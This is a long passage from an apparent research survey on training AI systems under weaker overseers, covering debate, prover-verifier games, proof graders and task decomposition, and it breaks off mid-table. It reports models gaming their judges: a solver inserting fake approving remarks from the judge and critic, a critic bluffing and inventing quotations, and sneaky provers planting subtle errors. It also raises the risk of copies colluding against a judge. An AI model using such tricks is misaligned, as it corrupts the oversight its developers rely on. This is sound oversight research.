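3. A weaker model reads the problem, the solution and the critique, and decides whether Alice's final answer is right. It does this eight separate times. This judge never changes during training.
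4. Alice's reward is *r*, the share of the eight verdicts in her favour, and Bob's is 1 − *r*.
5. The training algorithm makes responses with high rewards more likely.

Alice and Bob are the same model with different instructions. For each problem, the software picks one turn at random, has the model write any earlier turns once, and then samples several responses at the chosen turn. Each of these responses gets its own verdict, and the model is trained only on them. About half of every batch therefore trains the model to solve problems and half to criticise solutions.

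After training, Kenton and colleagues keep only Alice's first answer.

### What the critic added

In 2024, Arnesen and colleagues trained a small model, Llama 3 8B, to win debates about stories that the judge could not read, and the judge's accuracy rose by four percentage points. But they told each debater which answer to defend, so the experiment could not show whether the model's own answers improved. Rebuttals also seemed to matter little, since the judge was right 77% of the time after a debate and 75% after reading two opposing cases written independently. The trained debaters quoted almost twice as much of the story as they had before training, so much of the gain probably came from the extra evidence.

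In the DeepMind study, Alice chose her own answer and nothing was hidden from the judge except private reasoning. The model in training was a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The problems resembled those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong high-school students. Kenton and colleagues had the right answers but used them only to measure progress. They compared three sources of reward:

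| Source of Alice's reward | Training runs | Peak accuracy on held-out problems |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 3 | 72.63% |
| Judge with a critic | 4 | 74.74% |
| True answers | 1 | 77.30% |

The critic raised peak accuracy by 74.74 − 72.63 = 2.11 points. Replacing the judge with the true answers raised it by 77.30 − 72.63 = 4.67 points. The critic therefore recovered 2.11 / 4.67, or 45%, of the accuracy lost by relying on a fallible judge.

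That percentage is rough because it depends on a single run with true answers. If that run's peak were really 75.85%, the lower bound of its 95% interval, the share would be 66%. The researchers put the probability that debate has the higher peak at 99.9%, but acknowledge that this is overconfident because it treats several attempts at the same problem as independent.

The difference in accuracy after the peak matters more than the two-point difference at the peak. Without Bob, accuracy then fell while the judge's rewards kept rising, whereas with Bob it stayed near its peak. A developer without an answer key can't tell when accuracy peaks, so they can't stop training there. The table therefore makes the runs without Bob look better than they would in practice, because it reports each run at its peak.

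The capability gap in this experiment was small. The judge could solve 66.7% of the held-out problems on its own, eight percentage points below Alice's best score with Bob's help. The result is most relevant to a developer who uses last year's model to judge the next one, and much less relevant when the judge could not solve the problems at all.

### How the solver fooled the judge

Without a critic, Alice learned to include remarks in her solutions as if the judge or Bob had written them. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of her solutions contained such remarks, and by 60%, almost all did. She also took unjustified shortcuts, claimed more certainty than she had, and sometimes declared that the problem was flawed. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

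In one problem, a secretary always types the letter on top of a pile. The boss adds nine letters in order during the day, and by lunchtime the secretary has typed letter 8. The task is to count the possible typing orders for the afternoon. Alice reasoned that each of letters 1 to 7 is either still in the pile or not, which gives 2⁷ = 128 orders. She then added notes in which "Bob" found no flaws and the judge found the logic sound, and the real judge approved her answer. The correct answer is 704, because the secretary may have typed letter 9 before lunch or may type it at any point in the afternoon.

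Some judge hacking is harder to spot. In the experiments in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026), the answers that fooled AI judges were ordinary wrong solutions to school mathematics problems, so a team can't rely on scanning for strange text.

When Bob took part, Alice did not develop the impersonation trick, although she still took shortcuts. Some of the debates went as the theory intends. In one, Alice had to minimise an expression in three positive numbers, but no three positive numbers could produce the minimum she gave. Bob explained this within his limit of 100 words, and the judge checked his point and ruled against her.

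### How the critic fooled the judge

Bob also learned to exploit the judge's bias towards long arguments. In early runs without a word limit, Bob wrote much longer critiques and won on almost every problem. Kenton and colleagues report that Alice's accuracy then collapsed.

Limits of 50, 100 or 150 words kept the game balanced but did not make Bob honest. Early in training he often conceded that a solution was right, but by the end he rarely did. He complained, for example, that a problem did not say whether its numbers were real or complex, and he insisted in bold and capitals that solutions contained catastrophic flaws. The judge rejected many of these bluffs, but Bob occasionally dominated the game under the 150-word limit.

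The standard prompt told Bob to be an "honest broker" and to confirm correct solutions, while another told him to make the strongest case against Alice. He ended up behaving the same way under both, because he earned reward only for verdicts against her.

Bob has an advantage because he speaks second and can fit his attack to Alice's solution, while Alice has to write a solution that will survive any attack. A 150-word limit reduces this advantage but also restricts honest criticism, since a subtle error may take longer to explain to a weaker model.

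The judge was also hard to help. In a separate experiment, Kenton and colleagues kept Alice fixed and used the true answers to train Bob. Bob learned reasonably well when rewarded for saying whether a solution was right, but improved only slowly when rewarded for leading the judge to the right verdict. The judge's verdicts may have been too inconsistent for Bob to learn from, or too hard to change.

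Most theory of debate leaves this problem out. Lechner and colleagues point out that earlier analyses assume the debaters already know the judge. In training, debaters have to discover how the judge decides, and in doing so they learn both its standards and its weaknesses. Carro and colleagues, reviewing these results in October 2026, still described preventing judge exploitation as an open challenge.

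### Why a dishonest critic may be acceptable

Kenton and colleagues compare Bob to a defence attorney, who makes the strongest case available whatever the facts. Because users see only Alice's first answer, the researchers don't mind if Bob lies, as long as his attacks train Alice to answer correctly. However, they are concerned that his tricks were so crude and that they had to restrict him to keep him from winning with them.

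Wells and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen3 model on an easier set of mathematics problems, also with a weaker judge. The solver's accuracy rose even though the critic learned to win with spurious objections and the judge rejected more and more correct solutions. When the critic had two turns, it learned to call a solution correct in the first and attack it in the second, after the solver's last chance to reply. The published curves come from a single random seed. The model could already solve most of the problems, which Kenton and colleagues think is why Wells's team limited the length of its reasoning.

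It may seem odd that the solver improved while the verdicts got worse. But training algorithms of this kind typically compare several attempts at the same problem. For Alice to learn, a right answer only has to earn more than a wrong one. Here is an invented example with 100 solutions, of which 60 are right:

| | Judge alone | Judge with a bluffing critic |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers approved, of 60 | 54 (90%) | 24 (40%) |
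| Wrong answers approved, of 40 | 32 (80%) | 4 (10%) |
| Accuracy of the verdicts | 62% | 60% |
| Average reward for being right instead of wrong | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Matthews correlation coefficient | 0.14 | 0.33 |

The critic makes the verdicts slightly less accurate but triples the reward for being right.

The last row is the coefficient that Kenton and colleagues use to track the judge. If the judge approves *a* and rejects *b* of the right answers, and approves *c* and rejects *d* of the wrong ones, the coefficient is (*ad* − *bc*) / √((*a* + *b*)(*c* + *d*)(*a* + *c*)(*b* + *d*)). It is 1 for perfect verdicts and 0 for verdicts unrelated to the truth. For the judge alone, it is (54 × 8 − 6 × 32) / √(60 × 40 × 86 × 14), or 0.14. A team that tracked only the judge's accuracy would conclude that this critic did harm.

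Too much bluffing prevents Alice from learning. If Bob wins almost every time, Alice earns close to nothing whether her answer is right or wrong, so training doesn't push her toward right answers. This is probably why accuracy collapsed in the runs without word limits.

Debate was originally meant to teach both debaters to tell the truth, and accepting a dishonest critic gives up part of that goal. If only Alice has to be truthful, a supervisor can't trust Bob's critiques when checking the finished model's answers, so this kind of training doesn't also produce a reliable reviewer.

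Debate training may also make Alice more deceptive. Kenton and colleagues want accurate rewards mainly because a model rewarded for cheating may learn to cheat more widely. A coding agent that gets away with editing its own tests, for example, might learn to use any means that achieves its goal. But in their setup the same model spends half its training learning to win as Bob, sometimes by misleading the judge. They have not yet tested whether debate training makes a model more or less deceptive in other work, and they should do so before anyone uses the method on a model intended for release.

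### Weaker judges and misleading instructions

To test a weaker judge, Kenton and colleagues turned off the judge's private reasoning and limited its written response to fewer than 50 words, which sped up hacking. Debate with one critique resisted hacking better than the judge alone, and adding a rebuttal from Alice helped further. With the rebuttal, Alice's accuracy nearly matched her accuracy with the normal judge and one critique. Adding a rebuttal did not help the normal judge.

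The debates became more hostile and less honest. Bob invented quotations from Alice's solution and falsely claimed that she had misread the problem. Alice replied in capital letters and made accusations of her own. The extra round still improved the verdicts, perhaps because the judge went back to the mathematical details.

The researchers also told Alice to give a convincing wrong answer. At first she obeyed, sometimes mentioning the instruction in her solution. Later in training she ignored it and solved the problems properly, and her accuracy peaked at about the usual level. This happened with and without Bob, although the judge's verdicts stayed more accurate with him. When the researchers told both players to mislead the weakened judge, Alice still ended up solving the problems properly, but the judge continued to accept Bob's false claims of errors.

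This is good evidence that rewards can override a prompt. But a prompt is much easier to override than a habit of deception learned in earlier training, and Kenton and colleagues call the test relatively mild. Debate gives an accurate signal only if both players are trying to win. Two copies of a model that was already badly misaligned could cooperate to fool the judge, so the method has to start with a model that won't cooperate this way.

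### Alternatives that failed

Debate is complicated to run, so the researchers tried simpler remedies:

- They showed the judge two of Alice's solutions and asked which was better. Alice hacked this judge faster than one that saw a single solution.
- They made Alice write short, numbered steps. Her accuracy peaked lower and then fell faster, possibly because she spent effort on the format.
- They allowed draws, or used a critic that did not learn. In preliminary runs, both did about as well as having no critic, or worse.

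The result for the fixed critic matters most to anyone funding such a project, because a critic that doesn't learn is much cheaper. The evidence on fixed critics is mixed. Gould and colleagues (2026) sampled many responses and kept the best, as a stand-in for training. They found that critiques helped but that optimising the critic added little.

### Checking the critic's claims without a judge

*RLAC* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a different method to keep critics from hacking the judge. The critic names one fact that is probably false in a biography the writer has generated, or proposes one test that the writer's program will probably fail. An outside tool then checks the fact against Wikipedia or runs the test. If the tool confirms the error, the critic gets a reward of 1 and the writer gets 0. Otherwise the rewards are reversed.

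After this training, 88.9% of the stated facts in eight-sentence biographies written by Qwen3-8B were correct, up from 65.3%. A method that checked every fact reached 86.7% and produced slightly more correct facts per biography (25.1 compared with 24.3), but it needed 438,949 checks, while training with the critic needed 76,800. The gains on code were smaller. For one base model, the average score across several programming benchmarks rose from 55.1 to 56.6. Conventional training on test results reached 55.9 and used about 7.86 million test runs, compared with 192,000 for training with the critic.

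These experiments support training the critic. With a smaller model, the writer's biographies contained 21.6 correct facts on average when the critic was trained and 17.8 when it was fixed, compared with 19.6 before any training. The fixed critic led to a slightly higher share of correct facts (82.5% compared with 81.7%), but the writer achieved this by including fewer facts. On code, the share of the fixed critic's tests that exposed a real bug fell from 42% to 34% as the writer adapted, while the trained critic's share stayed above 39%.

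The outside check is essential. When Wu and colleagues replaced its results with random ones, the share of correct facts ended lower than it started. So this method can't replace debate on tasks without such a check. But many tasks are partly checkable, and a team can use a tool to settle the critic's claims where possible and an AI judge for the rest.

### Choices for a team that wants to try it

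The first run should be simple: one solution, one critique and the strongest judge the team can afford. The main decisions after that are these:

- Who speaks last. A rebuttal from the solver is worth adding if the judge is weak. Giving the critic another turn after the rebuttal is risky, as Wells and colleagues found.
- Length limits. Kenton and colleagues saw similar peak accuracy with limits of 50, 100 and 150 words, so 100 is a reasonable start. They enforced the limit with a penalty that grew with the number of extra words.
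- Learning rate. They cut it to a quarter of the value they used without a critic, to keep training stable with two players.
- Amount of data. With a fifth of the training problems, hacking set in sooner. A small pilot may therefore make the method look worse than it is.
- One model or two. A single model in both roles saves memory, but learning one role may interfere with learning the other. Separate models double the memory needed.

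Debate costs more than training with a judge alone. Every problem needs at least two responses, only half of each batch improves the solver, and the lower learning rate requires more steps. A run the size of the one in Wells et al., with a 30-billion-parameter model and 100 steps, costs about $250. Testing four setups with three random seeds each would cost about $3,000, and larger models or longer answers can easily multiply that by ten.

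### Curves that reveal failure

A team needs a few hundred problems with known answers that it never uses for training. It should plot the following as training proceeds:

| What to plot | Good sign | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| The solver's reward and true accuracy | They rise and level off together | Reward rises while accuracy falls |
| The judge's correlation with the truth | Stays level | Falls steadily |
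| Wrong answers approved | Stays level or falls | Rises: the solver is fooling the judge |
| Right answers rejected | Stays level | Rises: the critic is fooling the judge |
| The critic's win rate and length | Settle at moderate values | The critic wins almost always, or always writes up to the limit |
| Length of the judge's explanations | Stays level | Shrinks, as the judge stops checking |

Comparing rewards on training problems with rewards on new ones is a common check for overfitting, but it doesn't detect reward hacking here. Kenton and colleagues found that the gap was smaller when rewards came from an AI judge than when they were based on true answers, even in runs where Alice was hacking the judge. A trick that fools the judge on one problem tends to fool it on others, so high rewards on new problems are no evidence of good mathematics.

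A steady win rate can also mislead, because both players may be changing at the same speed. To check whether either was still learning, Kenton and colleagues had each version of Alice face slightly earlier and later versions of Bob. Alice kept improving until about 40% of the way through training, and Bob until about 25%. The researchers saw no clear sign of cycling, in which each new strategy beats the last but loses to an older one.

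Tasks with no answer key, such as judging whether a long research report is sound, are a harder problem. A judge may find it much harder to reject a persuasive but wrong argument there than in mathematics. Mathematics is difficult in a different way, because the judge had to rule on Alice's final answer. Even after finding a flaw in her reasoning, it might still have to solve the problem to know whether the answer was wrong. For tasks with no answer key, Kenton and colleagues suggest keeping a stronger AI judge out of training and using its verdicts in place of known answers. That would reveal errors that only the weaker judge makes, but not errors that both judges share.

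## Training models to write answers that are easier to check

Debate training relies on a critic to expose errors in a solution. A developer can also train the solver to write solutions in which errors are easy to see. Researchers call such solutions legible, and they usually train for legibility with a prover-verifier game.

Training a model only to answer correctly can make its solutions harder to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues trained a model from the GPT-4 family on school mathematics problems and rewarded it only for correct final answers. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions grew longer, solved the same problem in several ways and eventually became almost unintelligible. People with limited time made nearly twice as many errors judging these solutions as judging those from a less heavily trained model, according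 to OpenAI's summary of the work, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024).

### How the training loop works

The prover is a large model. The verifier is a small one, built with about a thousandth of the computing power. The researchers split the problems in two so that the models never trained on the same ones. Each round then goes like this:

1. The prover writes several solutions to each of the verifier's problems, some right and some wrong.
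2. The verifier learns to score the right solutions above the wrong ones, using the known answers.
3. The prover trains on its own problems in one of two roles, which the prompt assigns. As the helpful prover, it earns reward for correct solutions that the verifier scores highly. As the sneaky prover, it earns reward for wrong solutions that the verifier scores highly.
4. The new solutions join the verifier's training data. Both models return to their starting weights, and the next round begins.

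Suppose the helpful prover writes four solutions to a problem, and the verifier scores them 3, 1, 0 and 0. The top solution is 2 points above the average of 1, so it earns 2 if it is right and −2 if it is wrong. The other three earn −1 even if they are right, because they did not score above average. This penalty pushes the prover towards solutions that a small model can follow. Kirchner and colleagues also tried a reward that put correctness first, but training went worse. They suspect that the prover's two roles drifted into different styles, which let the verifier tell them apart without checking the mathematics.

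The sneaky prover's mistakes became subtler from round to round. In one problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna. An early sneaky solution set up the problem correctly but gave 5 × 9 as 36. A later one contained no arithmetic errors but made Shawna five times as old as Aliya, and so gave her father's age as 75 instead of 45.

### What people could check, and what it cost

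Kirchner and colleagues tested whether solutions written for a small model were also easier for people to check. They gave 75 contractors 45 seconds to judge each solution and collected 15,983 judgements. With each round of training, the contractors judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately and more quickly. By the end, these solutions were as easy to check as those of the untrained prover, and many more of them were right.

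The wrong solutions in this test were the helpful prover's own mistakes. The evidence on deliberate deception is weaker. In a pilot study, ten people were worse at judging sneaky solutions from later rounds, but they saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue may have affected the results.

Training worked when the verifier was between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's size, measured by computing power. When the verifier was a ten-thousandth of the prover's size, the prover ended up writing repetitive filler, and a verifier as large as the prover did not become harder to fool. Poor tuning might explain both failures, but a team should expect to try several sizes.

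The prover trained to write easily checked answers gained only about half as much accuracy as the one trained for correctness alone. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) puts their accuracy at about 60% and 80%, respectively. This difference is called the legibility tax. It may be overstated, because an earlier version of the correctness-only model might have been both fairly accurate and fairly readable. The problems are also far too easy to challenge current models, so the exact figures matter less now than the conflict between accuracy and legibility.

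### The missing guarantee

Kirchner and colleagues adapted a theorem by Anil and colleagues to prove that, at this game's equilibrium, the verifier accepts the helpful prover's correct solutions and rejects all wrong ones. But the proof assumes that the provers can produce any solution, and training may not reach the equilibrium. Hammond and Adam-Day (2025) argue in *Neural Interactive Proofs* that the underlying protocol also has important theoretical limitations.

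In practice, training stops when the sneaky prover can no longer fool the verifier. This shows only that one prover failed in the time it had. When Kirchner and colleagues trained new attackers, after the first round none beat a verifier one-hundredth the prover's size, but verifiers one-thousandth its size remained beatable until the fourth round. A stronger attacker might beat verifiers of either size.

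Readable solutions are useful even without the guarantee because their main benefit, making errors easier for people to spot, doesn't depend on the verifier. If a budget report gives a subtotal for each department, the finance officer can spot an implausible one, though a cleverly written false report could still fool them. A team can measure this benefit directly, and it declines gradually. The sneaky prover, which is trained to write convincing wrong solutions, is also useful because it can supply planted errors for testing critics.

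However, the helpful and sneaky provers were a single model with different prompts, so a developer who released it would be releasing a model trained to deceive on request. Using separate models avoids this and may also improve accuracy. The helpful prover got worse towards the end of each round, possibly because it shared weights with the sneaky one.

As in the original game, training needs tasks with known answers. Kirchner and colleagues did not test whether the habit of writing clearly carries over to tasks without known answers, so a team would have to hope that it does.

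### Separating solving from explaining

Training a model to write answers that are easier to check can make it less accurate, perhaps partly because the prover has to work out the answer and convince the verifier in the same text. Kirchner and colleagues suggested leaving the model's reasoning alone and training another model to rewrite it. They also worried that training the reasoning directly could teach a model to hide its intentions.

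Kim and Lee tried this in February 2026. They trained a solver, based on Llama 2 7B, only for correct answers and then froze it. A translator received each problem and the solver's solution, which it rewrote for a smaller verifier. In its faithful role, the translator had to keep the solver's final answer. In its sneaky role, it had to argue for a wrong answer, and it received the correct answer so that it could avoid it.

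| Model | Correct on 1,024 test problems |
|---|---|
| Untrained model | 9.6% |
| Solver alone | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% |

The translator therefore reduced accuracy very little. Kim and Lee acknowledge that the ordinary game may look worse here than it should, because its prover could not reason before writing its proof.

In this work, a translation is faithful if its final answer matches the solver's, as 99.8% did. It need not follow the solver's reasoning, so a reader can't use it to learn how the solver reached its answer. When the solver is wrong, as it was on 43% of the problems, a faithful translation has to present the wrong answer. In the theoretical version of the game, the translator then has the same incentive as a sneaky translator to hide the flaw. The training reward weakens this incentive because it is lower for the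 most convincing versions of a wrong answer.

The translations became shorter and better structured, but Kim and Lee did not test them on people, so nobody yet knows whether they are easier to check. So far, the experiment shows how to avoid losing accuracy, but not how to improve legibility while doing so.

### Learned graders for full proofs

A developer can check the final answer to a school problem against an answer key, but proofs often have no key. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a model to grade proofs instead. Mathematicians scored a sample of AI-written proofs as 1 (complete), 0.5 (minor gaps) or 0 (fatally flawed), and the grader learned to list each proof's flaws and predict its score.

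A grader rewarded only for its score could give a bad proof the right score and invent the flaws. Shao and colleagues therefore trained another model to check whether the listed flaws were real, and multiplied the grader's reward by that model's rating. The average rating rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the grader's scores stayed as accurate as before. They then trained the prover on the grader's scores, with a smaller reward for assessing its own proofs honestly.

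As the prover improved, its errors became harder to find, so the grader needed new training data. The researchers ran the grader many times on each new proof and had the checking model vote on every objection. A proof received the lowest score any run had given it if enough objections were confirmed, and counted as correct if no run found a real flaw. This procedure replaced human labelling in the last two rounds, and its labels agreed well with experts' judgments in spot checks.

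With a large search at test time, the system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate contest on which the best human score was 90. Experts graded these proofs, so the results don't depend on the system's own grader.

This is good evidence that a learned grader can supply a useful reward for difficult proofs, but not evidence about legibility, because one model ended up as both prover and grader, and nobody measured how easily people could check the proofs. The system also had no sneaky prover to attack the grader. With automatic labelling, a false proof whose flaw the grader never finds enters the training data as correct, and the grader learns to approve similar proofs.

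### Formal proof checkers

A learned verifier may become easier to fool as the prover gets stronger. A formal proof checker doesn't have this problem, because it is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from fixed logical rules. Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if a model writes nonsense, since the checker will reject it and the model can try again. The checker itself can be small enough for people to verify.

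Formal proofs used to take experts years to write. In October 2026, Anthropic and the verification company Theorem reported that Claude had proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries (Anthropic, *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, 2026). Smith reports that the proofs total 180 million lines (*Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026).

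A proof can be checkable without being legible. For Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026), Claude wrote 13 million lines in the proof language Lean in 11 days. The original proof ran to 129 pages and took people months to verify. Nobody will read the whole Lean proof, but nobody needs to, because Lean checks it.

People do need to read the statement that the proof establishes. A checker can confirm that the 1,024 lines of a budget add up to $48,310,000, but not that someone remembered to include every invoice. Software proofs have similar limits:

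- In the libraries project, some of the proofs show that a test program can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. They don't cover longer inputs, or a program that runs smoothly and gives the wrong result.
- kirancodes, in *Who Watches the Watchers*, asks what "verified as correct" means for a compression library that AI agents wrote and proved in Lean. One of its main theorems concerns compressing data and then decompressing it. A proof that the original data always comes back would also be possible for a program that never made anything smaller.
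- The cryptography company Succinct used Claude to verify one of its own protocols. In Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude*, the company reports that a mistake in the trusted base (the definitions and assumptions that the checker takes as given) had weakened a theorem. It found most such problems only after building a tool to help people audit the work.

In formal proofs, legibility matters mainly for the statement and its definitions, which are usually much shorter than the proof. A team that rewards a model for passing the checker should write the statement or have someone review it. Otherwise the easiest way to earn the reward may be to prove something weaker than the team wanted. Many questions that matter for safety, such as whether a research report is misleading, have no agreed formal statement.

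### A person questioning a fixed model

Without a formal proof, a person can still limit the risk of accepting a false claim if each check has a known chance of exposing an error. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (September 2026 version) works out the conditions for a scheme that involves no model training. The person chooses a check, the model supplies the details, and the person carries out the check. The person rejects the claim if any check fails and accepts it after a set number of passes.

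Let *q* be the highest chance that a false claim passes a check carried out correctly, and let *c* be the lowest chance that the person carries it out correctly. In the worst case, a false claim passes whenever the person carries out the check incorrectly, so it passes one check with probability at most 1 − *c*(1 − *q*).

Suppose a model claims that multiplying two grids of numbers, A and B, gives a third grid, C. The person picks a random list *t* of zeros and ones, multiplies B by *t*, then multiplies A by the result, and compares that product with C times *t*. If C is wrong, the two products differ at least half the time, so *q* is 0.5. Suppose the person carries out each check correctly 99% of the time.

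- A false claim passes one check with probability at most 1 − 0.99 × 0.5 = 0.505.
- It passes five checks with probability at most 0.505⁵, or 3.3%.
- A true claim can fail if the person slips or the model supplies bad details. If the model also gets each check right 99% of the time, a true claim passes all five with probability at least (0.99 × 0.99)⁵, or 90%.

To accept at most 5% of false claims and reject at most 10% of true ones, the person has to run exactly five checks. Four would let through up to 6.5% of false claims, and six could reject 11% of true ones. A more capable model can't push the share of false claims accepted above the limit, because it has to commit to C before it sees *t*.

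Most claims are harder to test this way. Suppose the claim is that every line of the budget matches its invoice, and the officer checks lines at random. If one line is wrong, each check has a 1 in 1,024 chance of finding it. Even an officer who makes no mistakes would need 3,067 random checks to bring the risk of missing it below 5%, so checking every line once would be quicker.

Training for legibility could help by making each check easier to do correctly. But the 99% is an assumption, and researchers have not yet measured such a figure in people. It would also have to hold against a model that gives accurate details in a confusing form.

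Questioning a model without checks of this kind does not give this protection. In simulations for the same work, Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned Claude Sonnet 4.6 about its answers to exam questions. On graduate-level science, Haiku accepted 67% of the right first answers and 15% of the wrong ones unchanged. On the harder questions of Humanity's Last Exam, it accepted 25% of the right answers and 32% of the wrong ones, so its approval was no longer evidence that an answer was right.

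### Measuring checkability

The most direct test is to give a fixed group of people right and wrong answers under a time limit, and record their verdicts and how long they take. A team should report the results for right and wrong answers separately. These invented figures show why:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 80% | 95% |
| Wrong answers rejected | 70% | 55% |
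| Accuracy, with equal numbers of each | 75% | 75% |
| Median time per answer | 40 seconds | 25 seconds |

Training made every answer more convincing, and checkers now accept 45% of the wrong answers, up from 30%. Someone who saw only accuracy and time would still conclude that training had helped.

The main study by Kirchner and colleagues is a good model for the rest of the design. They used only problems for which they had both right and wrong solutions, so that checkers could not do well just by recognising hard problems. They assigned solutions to people at random, limited each person to four hours and did not tell people whether their verdicts were correct. A team adapting the design should make three additions:

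- Include wrong answers from several sources. A model's own mistakes show how well people catch ordinary errors. Answers from a sneaky prover show how well they cope with deception.
- Compare the trained model with a cheap alternative. An existing model, prompted to rewrite the accurate solver's answers clearly, may do as well as a trained translator.
- Collect enough judgements of wrong answers. Detecting a rise in the share rejected from 80% to 85% takes about 900 for each version of the model, at the usual 5% significance level and 80% power. At 45 seconds each, that is about 11 hours of checking per version. The team will need more if each person judges many answers, because one person's verdicts are not independent.

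## Splitting a task into parts that people can check

Clear writing makes an answer easier to check, but some work, such as a 300-page report, is still too long for one person to check. Iterated amplification offers a way to divide it. Researchers originally hoped that chains of small tasks would lead to superhuman answers that people could trust. Even if no such chain exists, a team can split a long piece of work, have people check the parts and combine their verdicts.

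### Organising the checks

The research organisation Ought spent several years on this problem. Ought's *The spectrum* (2022) gives the example of finding out whether iron supplements would help someone. Suppose that a model answers this question with a review of 50 studies. A team could check the review in five steps:

1. Choose the split. Each part should have a right answer that doesn't depend on the other parts. Here, each part is one study. The checker confirms that the review reports it correctly, then answers questions like Ought's: did it study similar people, was it a randomised trial, and is the risk of bias acceptable?
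2. Decide what each checker sees. The checker needs the study, what the review says about it, and any shared definitions, such as what counts as a benefit. With too little context people misread their part, and with too much they end up reading everything.
3. Check the parts. Two people should check some of the parts separately, and the team should plant a few errors to measure how many the checkers catch.
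4. Combine the verdicts. The team should decide in advance whether one bad part is enough to reject the conclusion. Someone also has to check that the conclusion follows from the parts.
5. Spot-check the whole. One person reads the full review and looks for problems that no single part contains, such as a missing study or two parts that contradict each other.

### How errors add up

Suppose the conclusion depends on all 50 parts, and each part is right 99% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that all of them are right is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60%. To raise that chance to 95%, each part would need to be right about 99.9% of the time.

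Suppose an answer has 50 parts and each is right 99% of the time. The chance that all 50 are right is about 61%. If checkers find and fix 80% of the errors and leave the sound parts alone, each part is right 99.8% of the time, and that chance rises to 90%. But if checkers also wrongly object to 5% of sound parts, they will object to at least one part in 92% of the answers that have no errors. When a checker objects, people should therefore recheck that part before rejecting the whole answer.

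Redundancy also helps. If the conclusion would still hold after any two mistakes among the 50 parts, it is safe 98.6% of the time even with no checking. A team should therefore identify the parts the conclusion can't do without and give them to its best checkers.

Rechecking a few parts at random is a poor use of the final spot check, because if one part is wrong, a random sample of ten has only a 20% chance of including it. These calculations also leave out mistakes in the split and in how the team combines the parts.

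### Trials on algorithms, people and books

The first test of amplification used five artificial tasks. In one, Christiano and colleagues gave a model a rule for shuffling 64 items and asked where an item would be after as many as 63 shuffles. A program split each question in half. If the question was where an item would be after 40 shuffles, the first half was where it would be after 20, and the second was where an item starting from that position would be after 20 more.

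The model learned all five tasks almost as fast as one trained on the correct answers, but used about twice the computation per question. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 examples of how to split a question, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers. Accuracy fell slightly with each level of splitting, because each answer relies on several answers from the level below. Christiano and colleagues acknowledged that the experiment could not show whether people can split real tasks.

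Ought tested factored cognition, its term for solving a problem in small pieces, each handled by someone who sees little of the rest. In one set of experiments, which Ought (2018) called Relay, people worked on mathematical programming puzzles for ten minutes each and then passed their notes to the next person. They made 281 attempts at 40 puzzles and solved four. This is only weak evidence against splitting, because some participants couldn't have solved the puzzles alone and some introduced bugs that later participants inherited. Spending part of each turn organising the notes for the next person helped, as did writing tests for each subproblem.

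In other sessions, groups of seven to ten people split up reading questions from a US college entrance exam. Questions that take one person five to ten minutes took at least one to two hours this way, about 12 times as long. Most sessions limited people to 90 seconds for each piece, and Ought concluded that it would be better to limit how much they could read and write.

Ought then switched from producing answers in pieces to checking them in pieces. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) describes a design in which a judge who could read at most 650 characters supervised experts who had read a whole text. Ought (2020) reported results for 49 claims about film reviews, of which 24 were true. For each claim, one expert wrote supporting subclaims and backed them with quotations, and another picked quotations that undermined them. Each judge saw a single step of the argument and estimated how likely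 it was to hold. A claim passed only if every step passed.

This method accepted ten of the true claims and one false one, and rejected the rest, so it was right 69% of the time. Rejecting every claim would have scored 51%. Ought chose the pass mark after seeing the data, and another reasonable pass mark gave only 59%. The judges also disagreed widely about the same steps.

Under one pass mark, the method accepted nine false claims, and in eight of those cases the judges didn't notice that some evidence was missing. The opposing expert couldn't point this out because the rules allowed only quotations, and missing evidence can't be quoted. A team that uses this method should let objectors explain in their own words what is missing. Ought ended these experiments in 2019, before testing whether longer arguments with simpler steps would work better.

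*Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI, 2021) applied amplification to a realistic task. Software cut each book into about 200 passages, and a model summarised them. The model then summarised groups of 10 to 13 summaries, and usually needed two more rounds to reach a summary of the whole book. People trained the model by writing or comparing summaries at each level, without having to read the book. Collecting the same kind of training data on whole books would have cost more than 50 times as much per example.

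Pairs of labellers read 40 popular books and rated the model's summaries. More than 5% of the best model's summaries scored six out of seven, and more than 15% scored five, but on average they were much worse than summaries written by people. The model's summaries often read like lists of events. Ratings for whole books were lower than ratings for any of the separate steps, because errors had accumulated from one step to the next.

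The design made those errors hard to catch because labellers judged each summary only against the text the model had received, which above the lowest level consisted of other summaries. If a passage summary got a fact wrong, a higher-level summary that repeated the mistake would look accurate. Wu's team would have preferred to let labellers consult the book, but this would have complicated the task, and the models of the time could not read enough text at once. A team today should give whoever checks the combined result access to the original material.

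Wu and colleagues call their method an instance of iterated amplification, although they used a fixed rule to split the books and never trained a model to summarise a whole book in one go. Their savings are compatible with Ought's twelvefold overhead, because splitting is expensive when people have to do every piece and explain it to each other, but saves money when a model does most of the pieces and the alternative is for someone to read the whole book.

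### Rewarding each step of the reasoning

A related idea is to check every step of a model's reasoning. In process supervision, the feedback concerns each step, whereas in outcome supervision it concerns only the final result. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, compared the two at DeepMind using school mathematics problems. These are four of their setups:

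| Feedback | Wrong final answers | Faulty reasoning among right answers |
|---|---|---|
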